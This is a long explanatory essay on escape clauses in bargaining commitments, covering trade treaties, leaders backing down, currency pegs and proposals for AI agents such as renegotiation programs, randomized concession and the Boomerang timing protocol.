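An opponent can also punish flexibility by leaving no time to use it. In the used-car example under Kokotajlo's post, one side does this by calling off the deal if the other thinks for more than ten computing cycles. A commenter observed that human salespeople use the same trick when they say the price will go up if the customer comes back tomorrow.

The less a seller would lose by keeping to a deadline, the more credible the deadline is. Suppose a seller values the car at 8,000 and offers it for 12,000 to a buyer with a prepared limit of 10,000. If the offer lapses, the seller loses a possible profit of 4,000. One cycle later, it would do better to sell for 10,000 than to keep the car, so the buyer can ignore the deadline. But if another customer is waiting to pay 11,500, the seller loses only 500 by letting the offer lapse, so the deadline is credible. A seller that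 had bound itself to the deadline would also be credible, but would lose the whole profit if the buyer refused.

Short deadlines do the most damage to escape clauses that take a long time to evaluate. Suppose an agent and its opponent have both demanded 60, and the agent needs a thousand cycles to work out whether its clause applies, but the opponent allows only ten. If the agent yields when time runs out, the opponent gets 60 whether or not the clause applies. If it holds firm, both get nothing, and an opponent that the clause covers would have done better to wait. Such opponents therefore have a reason to let the agent think if they know it will otherwise hold firm. But some deadlines can't be extended, and an agent that holds firm then gets nothing because it could not finish thinking.

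Sellers can also rush a buyer into a promise before it notices a problem. The buyer can accept on condition that it may withdraw within a day. A seller with a sound car gives up little by agreeing, since few buyers will change their minds, but a seller hiding a defect gives up much more. A refusal is therefore some evidence that the car has a defect.

### Refusing to look

The blindfolded driver in Chicken protects itself by not learning what the other driver has committed to, but the other driver can still see the blindfold. An opponent that visibly refuses to look at an agent's terms has in effect made a commitment of its own, because the agent knows that those terms can't change what the opponent does.

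An escape clause that applies only against opponents that committed blindly rewards blind commitment. An opponent that looks first sees a firm demand for 60 and settles for 40. An opponent that commits to 60 without looking gets 60 from every agent with the clause and nothing from agents without it, so it does better than by looking only if more than two thirds of the agents it might meet have the clause.

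The refusal is also hard to make credible. An opponent that has not yet locked in its demand has a reason to look at the other agent's commitment first, because it could then settle for 40 with agents that have no clause. To be believed, it has to show that it can't look, or lock in its demand before the other agent commits.

The commenter who proposed the blindfold also suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved. The driver could then react to what the other car does without seeing whether its steering wheel is missing. Kokotajlo objected that a driver with the scanner would lose to one with only a blindfold. The commenter replied that giving up the scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it, so the tactic again depends on communication.

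An opponent may refuse even more firmly by ignoring all threats. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if people could see each other's dispositions, each would probably do best to keep promises and ignore threats. He also described how this could go wrong. Two people share an island, and one has enslaved the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave gains freedom by becoming someone who ignores threats. Later, the bomb's owner briefly forgets about the change and repeats the old threat to get a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. An escape clause in the threat could have saved them. An agent that ignores threats therefore has good reason to want threats to have escape clauses, since it would not give in either way.

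### Treating every exit alike

An agent with a narrow escape clause may still face refusal because others don't read the clause closely. In the earlier example, a promise that the agent withdraws 10 percent of the time is worth 25 to the partner, net of its preparations, while one withdrawn 80 percent of the time is worth −10. If only one in five agents with escape clauses has the narrow kind and the rest withdraw 80 percent of the time, a partner that relies on all of them loses 3 per promise on average. A partner that can't tell them apart does best to refuse them all.

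The partner gives up the 25 it could have earned from one agent in five by refusing, an average of 5 per agent it meets. If it can inspect an agent's clause for less than 5, it should do so and accept only the good ones. If inspection takes more than that, the blanket refusal is credible, because the partner would not gain by reconsidering.

A payment for withdrawing can make it unnecessary to inspect the escape clause. If an agent puts up a deposit of 50 that goes to the partner when the agent withdraws, the partner nets 30 whatever the clause contains. The agent pays an average of 5 with the narrow clause and 40 with the loose one, so offering the deposit is much more attractive to agents that rarely withdraw.

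Reading an escape clause closely can also be risky. DiGiovanni notes that agents may base their demands on coarse facts about an opponent because they worry that using detailed information would let others exploit them. For example, if a partner is known to accept any clause that passes a detailed test, others have a reason to write clauses that pass the test and still let them escape. A partner that rejects every escape clause can't be exploited this way.

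DiGiovanni's concern is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off. An agent that declines to take part in one might bargain harder against any agent that does, without checking whether that agent is more likely to concede. The same could happen to agents with escape clauses. An adversary that demands 60 from all of them gets nothing from those whose clauses don't cover deliberate pressure. Since it could have settled for 40, demanding 60 is again worthwhile only if more than two thirds of them concede.

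### Trade agreements

Governments often make promises with escape clauses, and other governments accept them. Almost all trade agreements let a country suspend its concessions in some circumstances without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a formal model to explain why.

In the model, two governments deal with each other repeatedly. Each would gain by raising its trade barriers while the other keeps its market open, but both do worse if both raise them. Domestic firms press for protection in each period, and nobody can foresee how hard they will press in later periods. In any period, a government can keep its word, pay a penalty to suspend its concessions for that period, or cheat without paying, which ends cooperation for good.

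Suppose that future cooperation is worth 50 to a government, and that raising barriers gains it 5 in an ordinary year and 90 in a crisis. Its best choice then depends on the penalty:

| Penalty for using the exit | Ordinary year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Uses the exit | Uses the exit |
| 20 | Keeps its word | Uses the exit, then returns |
| 60 | Keeps its word | Leaves for good |

If the penalty for backing out is too low, the government backs out all the time and its promise is worth little. If the penalty is too high, the government prefers to abandon the agreement in a crisis, because it would have to pay 60 to keep an agreement worth 50. If the penalty is moderate, the government pays without being forced, because paying allows it to return to the agreement. The trade organization only has to tell the other members that the government has paid.

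Rosendorff and Milner show that, with a suitable penalty for using the clause, both governments do at least as well as they would without it. They also argue that exits make agreements easier to reach, because governments have more reason to bargain hard over terms they expect to last forever. If this is right, an exit can make others more willing to deal.

The historical record fits the claim that governments more often use exits that carry smaller penalties. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade before the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments invoked that clause only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They could also impose antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, without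 paying compensation, and they have done so more than 2,000 times since 1970. But the penalty may not explain the whole difference, because the main clause also required the strictest proof of harm. In the negotiations that created the WTO, governments tried to make the main clause more attractive by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of its use.

Statistical evidence also suggests that exits encourage commitment. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, compared countries that had domestic antidumping systems, and so could use this exit, with countries that did not. Those with the systems were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The causation could run the other way, since countries that join are also more likely to set up an antidumping system, but the results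 held after they corrected for this. The findings mainly concern whether countries with an exit are more willing to commit, and are weaker evidence about whether their trading partners would have preferred a promise without one.

Arms control may be a closer comparison for agents that can threaten each other with disaster. Rosendorff and Milner note that several major arms treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and most of the SALT agreements, have no clause for temporary suspension, although some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer unexpected domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another possible reason is that a country can recover more easily from a year of higher tariffs than from a year in which its rival built missiles. If so, partners may accept escape clauses mainly where a lapse does limited and reversible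 damage.

### Leaders who back down

Leaders who threaten other countries seldom have a formal way to back out, but they can offer an excuse. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support that leaders lose at home when they back down from a threat. Like the exit penalties in the bargaining models, these costs help make threats credible.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), tested how much an excuse reduces this penalty. They asked 2,226 people, recruited online in the United States, to judge how a president had handled one country's invasion of another. Some read that the president had threatened to send troops, others that the president had promised to stay out. The president then either kept to this or reversed course. In some versions, a president who reversed course cited new information about the national interest, and military experts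 agreed with the decision. The table shows the share of people who approved:

| What the president did | Reversed with no explanation | Reversed citing new information | Did the same without reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out after threatening force | 29% | 65% | 51% |
| Used force after promising to stay out | 41% | 51% | 53% |

Without an explanation, abandoning the threat lowered approval by 22 points and breaking the promise lowered it by 12. With new information, the president who dropped the threat was 14 points more popular than one who had promised to stay out and done so. The president who broke the promise lost only 2 points, which could easily be chance.

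The 14-point gain probably overstates how much people reward a well-explained retreat. People who read about the president who stayed out all along were not told that military experts opposed getting involved, so some of the gain may reflect agreement with the experts. Levy and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), 39 percent approved of a president who backed down citing new information and 33 percent approved of one who had never made a threat. This smaller difference was not statistically significant.

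The excuse may not need to be very specific, or to come from someone the audience trusts. In an experiment reported in *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), Presidents Trump and Obama both reduced the penalty for abandoning a threat by describing the retreat as "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this excuse from him.

These results are reassuring for a leader who needs to retreat, but less so for one who wants an opponent to take a threat seriously. If a good excuse removes most of the penalty for backing down, an adversary that expects the leader to find one has more reason to hold out. The experiments measured the reactions of the leader's own public, so they can't show how often adversaries do this. A country that had relied on the president's promise to stay out might also have been much less forgiving than the public was.

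### Currency pegs

An exit can also cause trouble if others still deal with the agent but prepare for it to leave. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) studies governments that promise to keep a fixed exchange rate but can devalue if they accept the political damage. Workers agree on wages in advance. If they expect a devaluation, which would raise prices, they ask for higher wages. Higher wages raise unemployment unless the government devalues, so the expectation gives the government a reason to use its exit.

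A simplified example shows how the same exit can lead to two outcomes. Suppose a recession has left wages 3 percent too high for the level of employment the government wants. The government's gain from devaluing is the square of this gap, and its political cost is 16. If workers expected no devaluation, the gap is 3 and the gain is 9, so the government keeps its promise. If workers expected a devaluation of 2 percent and raised their wages to match, the gap is 5 and the gain is 25, so the government devalues. If the best devaluation closes 40 percent of the gap, the government devalues by exactly the 2 percent that workers expected.

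When the political penalty is between 9 and 25, the exit may work as intended or leave the country much worse off than an unbreakable promise would, depending on what workers expect. A country can suffer even if the government never uses the exit, because wages and interest rates already reflect the fear that it will. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment was 12 percent in 1989, compared with a European Community average of 9.6 percent. Italy's large public debt may also have contributed.

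The Exchange Rate Mechanism, which linked European currencies in this way, broke down in 1992 and 1993. In later work, Obstfeld argued that such crises can happen just because markets expect them, and that a shift in expectations can make a fairly credible peg fragile. Rosendorff and Milner suggest instead that the mechanism had become too rigid as it grew less tolerant of adjustments, and Britain and Italy dropped out in 1992. In Obstfeld's account, the exit was available enough for people to bet on it, whereas Rosendorff and Milner thought it had become too hard to use. Both could be true, since an exit can be difficult enough to stop routine adjustments but not difficult enough to discourage a bet on a large one.

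AI agents that make promises to many partners could face a similar problem. Suppose an agent has 100 units of computing power and promises ten partners up to 15 each, but can back out if their combined claims exceed 100. Normally each partner uses 8, for a total of 80. But if the partners expect the agent to back out, each may protect itself by claiming its full 15 while it can. If all ten do this, their claims total 150 and the agent backs out, even though no partner intended that.

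Obstfeld also considers a binding rule that allows devaluation only when an outside shock is large enough. Workers' expectations don't affect the size of the shock, so they can't trigger the exit. But the rule is hard to enforce on a government that would rather use its own judgment. A software agent may be better able to bind itself to such a rule, if the trigger measures something its partners can't influence. The computing agent, for example, could limit its exit to hardware failures.

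### One-off dealings and unbreakable promises

The trade model depends on states expecting to meet again, as they usually do. The government pays a penalty of 20 to keep future cooperation worth 50. If two AI agents will never meet again and nobody else will learn what they did, future cooperation is worth nothing, so neither has a reason to pay after using its escape clause. Each agent would instead have to hand over the money when it makes the promise, as with the deposit of 50.

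States also rarely bind themselves irrevocably, so a government that rejects a treaty because it has an exit clause can't expect to find another government whose promises are unbreakable. A partner choosing among AI agents might be able to find such an agent. In the earlier example, an unbreakable promise is worth 30 to the partner and a promise with the narrow clause is worth 25, so the agent with the clause has to make up the difference of 5 or lose the partner.

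The agent can often afford to compensate its partner for backing out. Suppose that in one case out of ten, keeping the promise would cost the agent an extra 200. An unbreakable promise then costs it an extra 20 on average. If it instead withdraws in those cases and pays the partner 50, its average cost is 5 and the partner still gets 30. Rosendorff and Milner compare trade escape clauses to the legal idea of efficient breach, which holds that breaking a contract and paying damages is sometimes better than carrying it out.

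Threats are harder to protect in this way, because no payment to the adversary would make it more willing to concede. But while an adversary usually can't predict whether a president will find a good excuse to back down, it might be able to read an AI agent's escape clause and work out how likely the agent is to do so. In the example where a month's delay destroys a fifth of the pie, an adversary that reads the clause and calculates a 30 percent chance that the agent will back down will settle for 40 at once, while one that can't read it and guesses 70 percent will hold out.

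## Can an exit be written that gives the opponent nothing to gain?

An opponent has a reason to trigger an agent's escape clause whenever doing so gets it more than accepting the agent's terms would. The clash rule has this weakness, because an opponent that would have settled for 40 can commit to demanding 50 and get it. Researchers have proposed two ways to remove the gain. In one, the agent never lowers its demand, and the exit only makes the resulting conflict less destructive. In the other, the agent gives in at random, just rarely enough that a large demand gets the opponent less on average than a fair one.

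### Keeping the demand and softening the conflict

Suppose two countries are about to go to war over a territory. They could hold a lottery instead, giving each the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war. Neither concedes anything, and both avoid the fighting. This is a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves both sides at least as well off whatever each was planning to demand.

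Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea for people who bargain through representatives. These people can't put odds on how their representatives will behave, so they look for new instructions that are sure to leave everyone at least as well off. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, extend it to agents that do have beliefs about each other and that act through computer programs. Each agent submits a program without having seen the other's, and the programs then read each other's code. A renegotiation program works like this:

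```
IF the opponent's program is not a renegotiation program:
    follow the default program
ELSE:
    work out what would happen if the two default programs met
    IF both sides propose the same improvement on that result:
        carry out the improvement
    ELSE:
        act as the default program would have acted
```

The default program is whatever the agent would have submitted otherwise, with the same demand in it.

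DiGiovanni gives an example in which agents A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A's default is to demand a 50 percent say, no matter what. B's is to demand 80 percent and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so B triggers the device. If both use renegotiation programs, they still make the same demands and fail to agree. But each also proposes that they fight for control without doomsday devices, and because the proposals match, they do.

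The outcome is still a conflict, and one side may lose everything. But B can't use the exit to get its 80 percent, because A never accepts less than 50. If A had no renegotiation program, B would trigger the device as before, so B keeps its full threat against opponents without such a program.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that an agent can't weaken its position by switching from its default program to a renegotiation program, provided that opponents don't treat it more harshly for having switched. If the opponent doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the agent acts as it would have by default. If the proposals match, the agent does at least as well as it would have by default.

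### Agreeing on the improvement

Two agents can agree that a doomsday device is a bad idea and still disagree about what to do instead. In the territorial dispute, the stronger country may accept only a lottery whose odds reflect its military strength, while the weaker one insists on even odds. Their proposals don't match, so they go to war. Each has a reason to insist on the improvement it likes best, just as it did with its original demand.

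DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program propose a list of acceptable improvements. If the lists overlap, a rule picks from the overlap an outcome that the two agents can't both improve on. The agents need to use the same rule, but they have little reason to fight over which one, because they can get the same outcomes under any rule by adjusting their lists.

What should an agent put on its list? DiGiovanni and colleagues use an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their employers, here called Ann and Ben. The employers value the possible results as follows:

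| Result | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both assistants choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant could use a flexible program that asks for its employer's favorite slot but yields to an opponent that never will. If Ann's assistant expects Ben's to use a flexible program, its best choice is a program that never yields. If Ben's assistant reasons the same way, neither program yields and Ann and Ben don't meet. The ability to read code doesn't help here, because each assistant chose its program by guessing which one the other would choose.

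Suppose Ann's assistant adds slot 3 to its list of fallbacks. Ben gets 1 from slot 3, the same as he would get by giving Ann her favorite slot, so his assistant gains nothing by holding out for the fallback. But if Ann's assistant also listed a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each employer on average, Ben's assistant could refuse slot 1, accept only the coin toss, and get Ben 2 instead of 1.

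In general, an agent should fall back only to outcomes that are no better for the opponent than if the agent had conceded fully. Conceding fully means accepting its own worst deal among those that waste nothing. If both agents follow this rule, their lists overlap at a point where each gets at least what it would have got by conceding fully. Ann and Ben each get at least 1, even if their assistants agree on nothing else.

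Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) applies this to mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather accept any demand than be annihilated, they avoid annihilation.

The guarantee is weaker in the demand game. If any split of a pie of 100 is possible, an agent that concedes fully gets nothing. Two agents that each demand 60 and lose the pie also get nothing, so the guarantee doesn't help them. It helps if the conflict would do further damage, or if something limits how much either side can take. For example, if neither agent can get more than 60, an agent that concedes fully still gets 40, so the guarantee is 40 each.

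Agents may agree on something better than the guaranteed minimum, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can't rely on this. An agent that is confident enough of getting its favorite deal has no reason to offer its opponent more than that minimum, so the original bargaining problem remains for anything above it.

### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that agents choose their programs independently. This assumption fits agents that commit without seeing each other's choices, but not an agent that announces its program early to influence what its opponent submits. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without this assumption, but adds that it needs more careful checking.

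Agents must also believe that opponents without a renegotiation program won't bargain harder against agents that have one. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this is reasonable because those opponents would gain nothing by it. But an opponent that judges others by coarse facts might still bargain harder, like a partner that rejects every escape clause without reading it.

Perhaps the hardest condition to meet is that agents can verify what their opponents would have done in other circumstances. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), an earlier post by DiGiovanni, explains why with two AIs, Friendly and Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down from a fight, and doesn't think a fight would be very bad for itself. It refuses to agree to soften any conflict, because Friendly would then have less to fear and might demand more. Friendly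 could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is harder than proving what it is demanding now.

The model also assumes that both agents know what every outcome is worth to the other, that they can read each other's code exactly, and that their programs always finish running. Real agents may not fully meet any of these conditions.

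### Stopping demands from rising

Friendly's temptation is the moral hazard problem again. In the earlier example, an agent sure of getting 60 would gain from demanding 70 only if the chance of a clash was below one in seven. If conflict also did 50 points of damage to each agent, that threshold would fall to one in twelve. A renegotiation program that removed the extra damage would raise it back to one in seven.

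DiGiovanni proposes two conditions an agent could meet to reassure its opponents. Participation independence means the agent makes the same demand it would have made if its opponent had not taken part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence means it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the opponent would not take part.

An agent can meet one condition and break the other. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that demands 60 whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known the opponent would stay out. This agent satisfies participation independence, because the opponent faces the same demand either way, but violates foreknowledge independence, because it raised its demand in the hope of a less severe conflict.

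Participation independence may be enough to persuade an opponent to join, since joining can't worsen its bargaining position. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, this condition holds automatically because each agent submits its default demand before learning whether the other renegotiates.

But opponents without a renegotiation program can still suffer. If an agent demands 60 out of 100 because it expects a softer conflict, and meets an opponent locked into demanding 50, the demands add up to 110 and nothing softens the conflict. If the agent had demanded 50, they would have split the 100 evenly. Foreknowledge independence prevents this clash, because the agent sets its demand as if no softening were available.

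Foreknowledge independence is also harder to achieve. An AI's developers may spend years making decisions about its training and strategy while expecting it to have a safe way out of conflict. Freezing its demand on the day of the negotiation wouldn't undo those decisions. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether opponents would insist on this condition, or whether participation independence is enough.

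Surrogate goals might make both conditions easier to meet. An AI that adopts its surrogate goal before it makes any bargaining decisions really cares about what its opponents will threaten, so it has no reason to raise its demands. Opponents might then need to verify only that the AI has the goal, instead of working out what it would have done without it.

### A flaw in the fallback

In 2026, DiGiovanni described a flaw in the version of the program that uses lists, and credited Lukas Finnveden with noticing it. The agent offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, no matter how few alternatives that opponent lists, so the opponent has less to lose by bargaining harder.

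In the scheduling example, suppose Ben's assistant could secure the coin toss, worth 2 to him, by putting it on its list, but considers insisting on slot 2 instead. Let *g* be the chance that Ann's assistant would accept slot 2. Without a fallback, insisting is worth 3*g* to Ben on average, which is better than the coin toss only if *g* is above two thirds. If Ann's assistant will always fall back to slot 3, insisting is worth 3*g* + (1 − *g*), which is better if *g* is above one half. With the fallback, Ann gets 1 whether or not her assistant accepts slot 2, instead of the 2 she could have had.

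Under the proposed repair, Ann's assistant would offer slot 3 only if Ben's assistant had not shortened its list because of the offer. If Ben's assistant dropped the coin toss to exploit the fallback, it would lose the fallback too, and the gamble would again be worth 3*g*. DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed that it works formally. The repair would also make the design depend more on verifying what an opponent would have done otherwise, because Ann's assistant would have to know what the list would have contained without the offer.

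### Giving in by chance

A renegotiation program doesn't help an agent whose opponent doesn't have one. Such an agent could instead give in some of the time, while making sure that the opponent doesn't profit from its demand.

The idea began with a deterministic rule. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky suggested accepting an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would have under a fair one. Suppose an agent thinks 12 points each would be fair, its opponent thinks the agent should get 11 and the opponent 13, and each gets 8 if they can't agree. The agent shouldn't accept 11 and 13, because that would reward opponents for adopting convenient ideas of fairness. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent, which gives the opponent less than the 12 it could have had and still gives both more than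 8.

In the discussion of the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful version in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves, 11 for the agent and 12 for the opponent. The objection was that an agent's idea of fairness would then affect only its opponent's payoff, so the agent could threaten to adopt a harsher one without lowering its own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's rule, carrying out that threat would lower the agent's payoff too. The half-point penalty in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* has the same purpose.

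A later version uses chance to reduce what the opponent can expect. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, takes it from Yudkowsky's story *planecrash*. As in the earlier example, an agent that thinks an even split is fair accepts a demand for 60 just under five times in six, so the demand earns slightly less than 50. In general, the agent accepts a demand for *D* with a probability just under *F*/*D*, where *F* is the share it thinks the opponent deserves. For a pie of 100 and a fair share of 50, this gives:

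| Opponent's demand | Chance that the agent accepts | Agent's average share | Average loss, as a share of the pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 17% |
| 70 | 71% | 21 | 29% |
| 80 | 63% | 13 | 38% |
| 90 | 56% | 6 | 44% |

The agent doesn't have to find out why its opponent made the demand or when it committed, as it would with an exception for blind opponents. It responds the same way to a careful strategist and to a simple program that can't do anything else. But the agent must be able to bind itself to the result of the draw. If the draw requires it to refuse a demand for 60, it loses the 40 it could have taken, and an opponent that doubts it will refuse has no reason to ask for less.

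### The cost of honest disagreement

When both sides are sincere, the loss is pure waste, because there was no exploitation to deter. In Kokotajlo's example, AI A thinks it should get about 67 and AI B thinks each should get 50. If A asks for 67, B accepts with a probability just under three in four, so they lose the pie about a quarter of the time. If B asks for 50, A accepts two times in three, because it thinks B deserves only 33. Both losses are large, but smaller than in Kokotajlo's story, where the AIs fought every time.

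A commenter on Samin's post pointed out that the losses are small in simple games, where reasonable ideas of fairness don't differ much. In a complicated dispute, these ideas could differ so much that the policy would be almost as bad as never giving in. Agents could avoid this by revising their ideas of fairness after many refusals. But if an agent's standard shifts whenever others reject it, opponents can reject it on purpose to shift it. Samin thinks an agent dealing with true aliens probably shouldn't revise its standard, and certainly not toward anything lopsided.

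The odds also create a trade-off between deterrence and waste. If the agent accepts a demand for 60 almost five times in six, the demand earns almost as much as asking for 50. The opponent then risks very little by trying it, and it will profit if even a few of the agents it might meet always give in. One of the comments on Yudkowsky's post makes this point, concluding that the penalty must be steep enough to outweigh the gain from those few. The table shows how steep, for an opponent choosing between demands for 50 and 60:

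| Chance that the agent accepts 60 | Share of pushovers that makes 60 the better demand | Chance of losing the pie if the disagreement is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | More than 2% | 17% |
| 80% | More than 17% | 20% |
| 70% | More than 44% | 30% |
| 50% | More than 67% | 50% |

An agent that accepts half the time deters its opponents unless two thirds of the other agents are pushovers, but it fails to reach a deal in half of its encounters with honest opponents that want 60.

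An opponent can also exploit an agent that judges each offer separately, by demanding 90 and then asking for 50 if the agent refuses. The agent accepts the first demand five times in nine, so the opponent averages about 72. Samin suggests that an agent facing such an opponent should always reject the first offer, explain its policy, and randomize only on the opponent's final offer. A commenter replied that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as losing their alternative. An agent that refuses to reopen talks would miss good deals, and it often can't tell an honest improvement from a tactic.

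To set the odds, the agent must also know what its opponent stands to lose. An opponent that would get 20 from a conflict is harder to deter than one that would get nothing, so the agent should accept its demand for 60 less than three times in four. Opponents therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much a conflict would hurt them, because the agent would then give in more often. Samin advises refusing outright if the agent knows nothing about its opponent's payoffs. One commenter objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling toward the car knows nothing about the boulder's payoffs either, and should obviously swerve. Samin answered that the agent can yield to a boulder as long as doing so doesn't bring more boulders, so the agent still has to find out where the boulder came from.

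### When the opponent expected something else

Everything so far assumes that the opponent chooses its demand in response to the agent's policy. In the 2023 post, DiGiovanni argues that there is little reason to be confident that it does. The agent doesn't adapt its policy to its opponent's, to avoid being exploited. The opponent may do the same and commit to 60 without looking at the agent's policy, expecting most agents to give in. This is a mistake if it meets an agent that randomizes whether to give in, but by then it has already committed and the pie is at risk.

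DiGiovanni also considers whether the policy could work because nearly all capable agents adopt it independently. They might do so if one way of bargaining were the most effective. But the most effective way to bargain depends on whom an agent bargains with, so AIs that learned from different opponents could reach different conclusions, even if they shared a decision theory. They might also face high-stakes negotiations before they were very good at bargaining.

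A commenter on Samin's post describes the two sides' positions as symmetric. Both want to adopt a fixed policy, the target so that others will stop threatening it and the threatener so that others will give in. Nobody can conclude that the threats will stop unless something breaks this symmetry. Targets might help one another, for example, but other factors could favor the threateners.

One reply is that the policy limits the damage even when it fails to deter. Against an opponent that has locked in a demand for 60, the agent loses the pie one time in six, while an agent that always refuses loses it every time. Samin stresses this advantage, which holds whatever the opponent expected. Another reply is that unfair demands are riskier than fair ones. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that more kinds of agents will agree to a fair demand and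 that aggressive demands probably won't be the norm. DiGiovanni even expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. The dispute is over whether anyone can be confident enough of that outcome to leave the problem alone.

DiGiovanni has the stronger argument about deterrence, because an agent can't deter an opponent that has already committed. But an escape clause is meant to help after deterrence has failed, and giving in with some probability does help then.

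### The two designs compared

To compare the designs, suppose again that conflict destroys the pie of 100 and does 50 points of damage to each agent. The agent has asked for 50, and its opponent has already locked in 60 without looking. Because conflict now hurts the opponent more, the agent can give in more often. If the agent accepts 10 times in 11, the opponent gets 50 on average, and if it accepts less often, the opponent gets less. The table omits the small reduction in acceptance rate needed to keep the opponent's average below 50.

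| Agent's design | Agent and opponent, if the opponent has no renegotiation program | Agent and opponent, if it has one |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | −50 and −50 | −50 and −50 |
| Renegotiation program | −50 and −50 | 0 and 0 |
| Gives in 10 times in 11 | 32 and 50 | 32 and 50 |
| Both, giving in 5 times in 6 | 25 and 42 | 33 and 50 |

The renegotiation program gives the opponent nothing to gain, but it works only if the opponent has one too, and even then the agents don't get the pie. Giving in at random works whether or not the opponent has such a program, and the agent does much better on average. However, the agent accepts 40 most of the time and has a 1 in 11 risk of the full conflict.

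That risk becomes more troubling as the stakes rise. If conflict did 1,000 points of damage to each side, the agent could safely give in about 99 percent of the time. Its average result would be about 30, almost the same as before. But in about one such encounter in 106, the agent would have to go through with the conflict. A renegotiation program could replace that outcome with a result of 0 if the opponent also had such a program and the two agreed on the improvement.

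An agent can combine the designs, because the default inside a renegotiation program can be any program, including one that gives in at random. But if the agent still gave in 10 times in 11 and the program raised the payoff from the remaining conflict to 0, an opponent that demanded 60 would average about 55 and would gain from the demand. The agent therefore has to give in less often, 5 times in 6.

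The agent can't single out opponents that have a renegotiation program and give in to them less often, because participation independence rules out bargaining harder against those that take part. If it gives in at the same lower rate to everyone, a demand for 60 earns 50 when conflict is softened and 42 when it isn't, so an opponent that has locked in 60 does better with a renegotiation program than without one. The agent also does worse against opponents without a program, averaging 25 instead of the 32 it would have got by giving in more often.

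## What must outside systems provide for an exit to work?

An agent that gives in at random must convince its opponent that it will act on the result of the random draw, and an agent with a renegotiation program must let its opponent read the code. Two agents with no reason to trust each other can't arrange this alone. They need an outside system that records when each one committed and shows whether a commitment has unstated exits.

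### A waiting period with sealed decisions

The Boomerang protocol is a detailed proposal for handling the timing. It runs on a shared platform, such as a blockchain or an international body, that can establish when each agent published its commitment. The name compares a commitment to a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it out, giving the driver one chance to catch it. The protocol has four rules:

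1. Every commitment stays provisional for a fixed time after the agent publishes it. Nobody can shorten this period, because agents would then race to end it.
2. Before the period ends, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment and sends the platform this decision in sealed form. It opens the seal afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has good reason not to reveal it to an opponent.
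3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision if the other agent's waiting period ends first.
4. An agent may also let an earlier committer's decision depend on its own later one, but the earlier committer can refuse.

The seal is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the decision and a random number. The code hides the decision, but anyone can later check that the two match.

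In the protocol's worked example, Alice and Bob play Chicken with a one-minute waiting period and three minutes until they would crash. A driver who gets their way scores 10, one who swerves into the bushes scores −20, and a crash gives each −100. One second in, Alice publishes a commitment to drive straight. Bob, who hasn't seen it, publishes the same commitment a second later.

If both commitments were already binding, Alice and Bob would crash. Under the protocol, Alice seals a decision to keep her commitment. Bob seals a decision to withdraw his if Alice keeps hers, which the third rule allows because his waiting period ends after Alice's. When they open the seals, Alice's commitment becomes binding and Bob's lapses, so he swerves.

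Bob can't make Alice withdraw by deciding to drive straight whatever she does, because she can't see his decision. Both that decision and the conditional one get him 10 if she withdraws, but if she doesn't, the conditional one gets him −20 instead of −100. Alice can therefore be fairly confident of winning. She does better to keep her commitment unless she thinks there is more than a 27 percent chance that Bob will drive straight regardless.

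This avoids the crash, but the result still depends on what the two drivers did in the first two seconds. Suppose Bob notices after 37 seconds that they could both stop, with Bob declaring Alice the braver driver and paying her 1. Alice would get 11 and Bob would get −1, so both would gain. But under the first three rules, Alice would have to give up her commitment first, and Bob could then break his word. The fourth rule lets Bob publish his offer as a new commitment. Alice can then make her withdrawal conditional on Bob keeping to the offer, so he keeps to it.

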